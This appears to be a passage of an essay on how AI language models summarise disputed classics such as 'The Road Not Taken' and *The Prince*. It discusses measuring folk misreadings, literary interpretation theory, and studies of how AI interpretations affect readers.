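| "The Road Not Taken" | Walkers had worn the roads about the same | One way leads on to another |

These passages justify different changes. Frost's line about wear should make a model withdraw the claim that one road was plainly less worn. The passage on slavery should make it add something about Nietzsche's politics while keeping a correct statement that he opposed antisemitism. Simply counting changed answers would therefore penalise some good responses. If the only challenge is "I disagree", a good response would keep the reading and ask what the objection is.

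The test also needs less publicised misreadings, to check the prediction that models avoid a famous misreading more often than an obscure one. Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is a reasonable candidate, though at best an intermediate case, because economists have often discussed how it is misread. Many people take it as a general law that markets turn selfishness into public benefit. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith uses the phrase once, about merchants who prefer to invest at home, and elsewhere warns that people in the same trade tend to conspire against the public. Researchers should also include several more obscure misreadings.

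Suppose a model gives the folk reading in 36 of 50 answers to a neutral prompt about *The Prince*. That is 72%, but another 50 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show this uncertainty. With *p* = 0.72, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This comes to 0.704 ± 0.121, or about 58% to 83%. The folk reading is very probably this model's majority answer to that prompt, but 50 answers are too few to distinguish a modest majority from a large one. Even if all 50 answers had given the folk reading, the interval would be 93% to 100%, so the model might still sometimes give another reading.

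The calculation assumes 50 independent answers to one wording. If the researchers used five wordings ten times each, they might get 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 folk answers, or 10, 10, 10, 6 and 0. Both sets add up to 36 out of 50, but in the second the model's reading depends heavily on the wording, so the 72% would be misleading on its own.

### Can models do the coding?

Collecting 50 answers to each of three kinds of prompt for each of five works gives 750 answers per model, not counting follow-ups. Using another model to sort them would save a lot of work, but the evidence for doing so is weak.

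Wang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Poller*, tested how well models judge interpretations of poetry. They collected 40 unpublished Chinese poems from five poets and had GPT-4 Turbo interpret them. The poets scored the interpretations of their own poems, averaging 79.08 out of 100. Four models then scored the same interpretations, and all scored them higher than the poets had, by 8.6 to 14.4 points. The gap was largest for GPT-4 Turbo, which was scoring its own interpretations.

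Telling the judges to play the poem's author, with biographical details and critics' comments, helped when they also had to state that role before scoring. GPT-4 Turbo's error fell from 14.4 points to 6.1. But these errors are based on average scores, so a judge could overrate one interpretation, underrate another and still look accurate. The models are also old by now.

Role-play would be a poor choice for disputed classics. A model's portrayal of Machiavelli has to assume an answer to whether he taught that the ends justify the means, which is part of what the coders are trying to judge neutrally.

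Sorting answers into groups may be easier than scoring them out of 100, but it can also lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimated how often researchers would draw a wrong conclusion from texts that a model had labelled. The risk averaged about one in three even for the best models it tested. It ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models when identifying ideology or how a text frames an issue. Identifying a reading of Nietzsche is probably closer to the second kind of task.

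Coding errors can make real differences between models look smaller. Suppose a coding model recognises 90% of folk answers but also labels 30% of the other answers as folk, perhaps because they mention the folk reading in order to reject it. A model that gives the folk reading 70% of the time would appear to do so 72% of the time, which is nearly right. But one that gives it 20% of the time would appear to do so 42% of the time, so the measured difference between the two models would be 30 points instead of 50.

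At least two specialists should therefore code a random sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. The coding model should label the same sample, so researchers can measure its errors for each group and each book. If the specialists can't agree on whether an answer gives one scholarly reading or several, the categories need to be revised before a model applies them to thousands of answers.

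## What a good short summary of a disputed classic contains

A model could give the same reading of *The Prince* in all 50 answers and keep it through every objection, and that reading could still be poor. To judge the answers, a coder needs some idea of what a good summary contains. A three-sentence summary has room for perhaps 80 words, so the writer has to choose which reading to put first, whether to mention a rival, and how much evidence to include.

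### The case for the popular reading

There are decent reasons to include the folk reading. Someone who asks about "The Road Not Taken" may have just heard it at a graduation and want to know why the graduation speaker chose it. An answer that covered only Frost's irony would leave them puzzled. The folk reading is also part of the work's reception. For example, explaining why people call a scheming colleague Machiavellian requires mentioning what they think Machiavelli taught.

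A more ambitious argument is that authors don't control what their works mean, so a reading that millions of people share can't simply be wrong. The best-known attack on the author's authority is *The Intentional Fallacy*, in which the American critics Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946) argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. Wimsatt later said they had meant this to cover interpretation too.

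"The Intentional Fallacy" gives the hypothetical example of a critic writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether his line about mermaids alludes to John Donne. It argues that Eliot's answer would have nothing to do with the poem. By the same reasoning, Frost's letter about a "mock sigh" can't settle how the speaker of "The Road Not Taken" sighs.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's claim that a poem "belongs to the public" supports the folk reading less than it seems to. They mean that a poem is made of shared language, which anyone can check with a grammar and a dictionary, not that the most popular reading is correct. Frost's line about how worn the roads were is public evidence in this sense, and it would count against the folk reading even if none of his letters had survived.

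Wimsatt and Beardsley limit their argument in "The Intentional Fallacy" to literature. They say a practical message succeeds only if its readers correctly infer the intention behind it. *The Prince* gives advice and the *Origin* makes a scientific argument, so the theory doesn't justify ignoring what Machiavelli or Darwin meant.

### What the author was doing

Quentin Skinner gives the best reply to Wimsatt and Beardsley. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), he rejects both the approach that treats the text as the only key to its meaning and the approach that lets religious, political and economic circumstances determine it. He thinks readers also need to know what the author was doing in writing the text. *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* gives promising, warning and criticising as examples of what Skinner means. In *Interpretation and the understanding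 of speech acts*, Skinner develops the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin.

In *The Prince*, for example, Machiavelli says that a prince must learn how not to be good. This could be sincere advice or satire. Readers can't tell which from the words alone, but his letter to Vettori is useful evidence.

In his 1969 essay, Skinner also warns against a "mythology of doctrines", the expectation that every classic author had a doctrine on each standard topic. The popular reading of Machiavelli looks like a case of this, because it turns advice about keeping a state into a general theory of right and wrong.

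Skinner's critics think he asks too much of readers. According to *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, studying the language of an author's time is a valuable rule of thumb, but people can understand a text without doing it. That seems right for Frost, since a reader who has never heard of Edward Thomas can still notice that the speaker contradicts himself. So a short summary can leave out the historical context when readers can see the point from the text alone.

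### Communities of readers

The literary theorist Stanley Fish offers the folk reading its strongest support. In *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?*, he argues that a text never rules out a reading by itself. Readings become acceptable or unacceptable within an "interpretive community", a group of readers who share habits of interpretation. In his example, the critics Kathleen Raine and E. D. Hirsch both cited the word "forests" in William Blake's poem "The Tyger", Raine as evidence that the tiger was evil and Hirsch as evidence that the poem celebrated it. Fish concludes that critics see such facts only through an interpretation they already hold. Graduation speakers could be such a community, in which the line about wear hardly matters.

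The critic Wayne Booth objected that he had never met a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* who missed the jokes against Mr Collins, so there must be some core of agreement about the text. Fish replies that the agreement is among readers and could change. A newly discovered letter, for example, might persuade scholars that Jane Austen was celebrating the country gentry rather than mocking them. Fish may be right, but his example also shows that evidence can change how a community reads a text, so a defender of the folk reading would still have to account for the line about the roads.

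Fish agrees with Booth that readers are right to rule out some readings, and nothing in Fish's theory favours the largest interpretive community. A student going to a seminar needs to know which readings the people there will accept.

In *Interpreting the Variorum*, Fish (1976) wrote that his view "relieves me of the obligation to be right" and required him only to be interesting. A critic can take this position because other critics know the text and will argue back. People who ask for a summary often haven't read the book, so they can't tell what the summary has left out. This is the best reason to lead with scholarship, which has at least had to survive objections from people who know the text.

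When scholars disagree about a classic, the safest opening is usually a point they agree is in the text. Strauss and Skinner draw different conclusions about Machiavelli, but both accept that he tells rulers to do evil when they must. The summary can then give the folk reading as what many people believe. If the user asks what a graduation speaker meant by quoting Frost, the folk reading should come first, because the question is about how people understand the poem.

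### Three separate judgements

Hershcovich and colleagues propose three judgements, on errors, support and plausibility, that can also help a writer check a summary. Support includes how fairly the summary treats rival readings and whether its evidence bears on its claim. For example, a summary could quote *si guarda al fine* correctly but offer it as proof that Machiavelli thought the ends justify the means. The support would be weak, because in that clause he is describing how the crowd judges a prince.

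Hershcovich and colleagues want plausibility ratings to allow for readings that can both be true. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen that compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the new Jerusalem. The comparison may hint at the woman's approaching death and also be gently funny, so experts should rate the two readings independently. When readings exclude each other, experts can divide a total of 100% between them.

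Averaging experts' confidence in a reading would lose information. Suppose two experts each think there is a 50% chance that *The Prince* is satire. In another pair, one expert says 100% and the other says 0%. Both pairs average 50%, but a summary should say "scholars are unsure" in the first case and "scholars disagree" in the second.

### Improving a summary of *The Prince*

Here is an invented summary with several common faults:

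> *The Prince* is a guide to power that Niccolò Machiavelli dedicated to Lorenzo the Magnificent. Its message is that the ends justify the means, so a ruler may do whatever he likes to get ahead. The book is so ruthless that its author's name became an insult.

The summary contains two errors. Machiavelli dedicated the book to Lorenzo the Magnificent's grandson, and he does not let a ruler do whatever he likes, since he tells princes to do good when they can and to leave their subjects' property alone. The summary also offers no evidence from the book. Its last sentence describes how the book was received, which can't show what its message is. Experts would probably disagree about how plausible the summary is. A follower of Strauss might accept that Machiavelli taught evil, but few specialists would accept "whatever he likes to get ahead".

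The corrected summary reads "a ruler may do whatever he must to keep his state" and names the right Lorenzo. A fact-checker might now pass it, but it still gives the popular reading without support.

The next step is to replace the slogan with the advice behind it: rulers should do good when they can, but lie, break promises and use cruelty when they must. The summary can leave out the dedication, which doesn't help explain the advice.

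The summary should then present the slogan as something people say about the book and explain why it is too broad. Agathocles, who won power but no glory, is a brief example. The popular correction, "Machiavelli never said that the ends justify the means", would suggest a milder book than he wrote.

Finally, the summary should mention the scholarly dispute. "Scholars have interpreted the book in many ways" would be true of almost any classic, so the sentence has to name the positions. The result is:

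> In *The Prince* (around 1513), Niccolò Machiavelli advises rulers to do good when they can, but to lie, break promises and use cruelty when keeping their state requires it. People often sum this up as "the ends justify the means", but the phrase is not in the Italian text and overstates his view, since he denies glory to a ruler who took power by murdering his fellow citizens. Scholars disagree about whether he was teaching evil or treating it as a last resort.

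This is nearly twice as long as the original, and it still leaves out Machiavelli's republicanism and Berlin's two moralities. Anyone who thinks the book is a satire could also object to "advises", which implies that the advice is sincere. If there is room for only one sentence, the first can stand alone.

### False balance

Adding a second reading can make a summary worse. The sentence "Some readers think Frost's traveller chose the less worn road, while others think the roads were equally worn" presents the wear on the roads as disputed, although the speaker says that walkers had worn them about the same. A better sentence would report what he says and add that he expects to tell the story differently one day. The poem does leave open whether his sigh expresses regret or contentment, so a summary should give both possibilities.

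The number of people who hold a reading is a poor guide to how much space it deserves. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that a common position can be badly argued and a rare one carefully supported. They also warn that a model can learn to sound like a cautious scholar while making unsupported claims. For example, "Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche supported German nationalism" sounds cautious, but there is no such dispute, though scholars do disagree about how to interpret his remarks on slavery.

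It is true that many people read the poem as praise of nonconformity, but writing that the poem "can be read" that way suggests that the text supports them. Orr's more careful claim, that the poem both is and isn't about individualism, belongs in a longer summary because he supports it with evidence from the whole poem.

### What AI interpretations do to readers

One good experiment has tested how AI interpretations affect poetry readers. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 400 English-speaking adults in the United States to three groups. Of these, 141 got no help, 115 saw one interpretation by GPT-4o, and 144 could see three. Everyone read the same three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes. For each poem, they picked out a striking word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's voice and a feature of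 style, then explained what each contributed.

Two trained graders scored the explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's own interpretations averaged 4.00.

| Group | Average score for interpretation | Effect on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI interpretation | 1.65 | (comparison group) |
| One AI interpretation | 2.52 | Higher |
| Three AI interpretations | 2.25 | No significant difference |

The odds of giving a higher enjoyment rating were about 2.6 times as high with one interpretation as with none. But when the researchers grouped readers by experience, only those who had never taken a college humanities course enjoyed the poems more. Experienced readers who could see three interpretations became less confident in their ability to interpret the poems.

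Some of the improvement in scores came from copying. In the group with one interpretation, 15.4% of the responses were identical to GPT-4o's text. Without these, the group's average would be about 2.3, still well above 1.65, though this comparison is only suggestive because people chose whether to copy. For about half of the responses in the two AI groups, people reported not using the AI at all, and these responses also scored higher than those from people who had no AI to look at. A visible interpretation may influence readers who think they are ignoring it.

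This should worry anyone whose model gives a folk reading, but Zhi and colleagues didn't test folk readings. The graders had rated all the AI interpretations highly, and none was a popular misreading. The researchers also didn't take the AI away afterwards to see whether people had learned anything.

The results for three interpretations are weak evidence against mentioning a rival reading, because the three texts discussed different features of a poem and weren't sides in a dispute. Readers also had to click to see the second and third, and they opened all three only 45.6% of the time. Some readers said the AI's answers made them feel inadequate or left them nothing to add, but one clause about a scholarly disagreement might not have that effect.

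### How one answer hides the others

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) describe the risk of giving only one reading. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out its meaning. They accept that models often have to choose, and object only when the choice causes harm. People make such choices too, but a model makes them for a huge number of users, who may take its confident prose as the final answer.

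The taxonomy lists nine possible harms. It mostly concerns words such as "qualified" and "hate speech", so the examples in the middle column below apply its categories to classics.

| Harm | What it could mean for a classic | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | A reader stops weighing up interpretations | Argument, with museum chatbots as an example |
| Pedagogical erosion | Students get worse at interpreting | Studies of learners, including in school mathematics |
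| Displacement of interpretive authority | Developers settle a reading that critics and teachers used to debate | Cases, such as judges consulting chatbots |
| Epistemic narrowing | A reader never hears of the rival readings | Measurements of how models define terms like "democracy" |
| Normative smuggling | A moral verdict on Machiavelli passes for a description | Measured differences in how models define hate speech |
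| Interpretive lock-in | Later study guides copy the model's reading | Argument, and examples of reused model labels |
| Monoculture | Every model gives the same reading | Measured similarities in models' opinions and choice of famous names |
| Breakdown of shared meaning | People with different summaries argue past each other | Argument, and research on politically tuned models |
| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | Readers lose patience with open questions | Argument, citing magazine articles |

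Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not measure any of these harms and left that to later work. The evidence they cite for narrowing, smuggling and monoculture is mostly about what models write, and it doesn't show that users know fewer interpretations as a result. Their evidence on learning comes closer to showing harm to people, but it isn't about readings of classics.

Their one example from a classic novel is a Khan Academy chatbot's explanation that the green light in *The Great Gatsby* "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". They object that this treats a symbol that is open to interpretation as settled. The example is weaker than it looks because the word "my" suggests that the chatbot was playing Gatsby, who could reasonably have a single view of his own longing.

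As a remedy, they suggest that chatbots show several interpretations side by side, with brief reasons, or let users switch between a best guess and the alternatives. The poetry experiment is some reason to be cautious about showing several full interpretations by default. A sensible compromise would be a short summary that names one serious rival interpretation, with a longer account on request, but nobody seems to have tested this on readers. A simple test would be to give one group the folk summary of *The Prince* and another the revised version, then ask both to read the chapter on Agathocles and explain what Machiavelli thinks of him.
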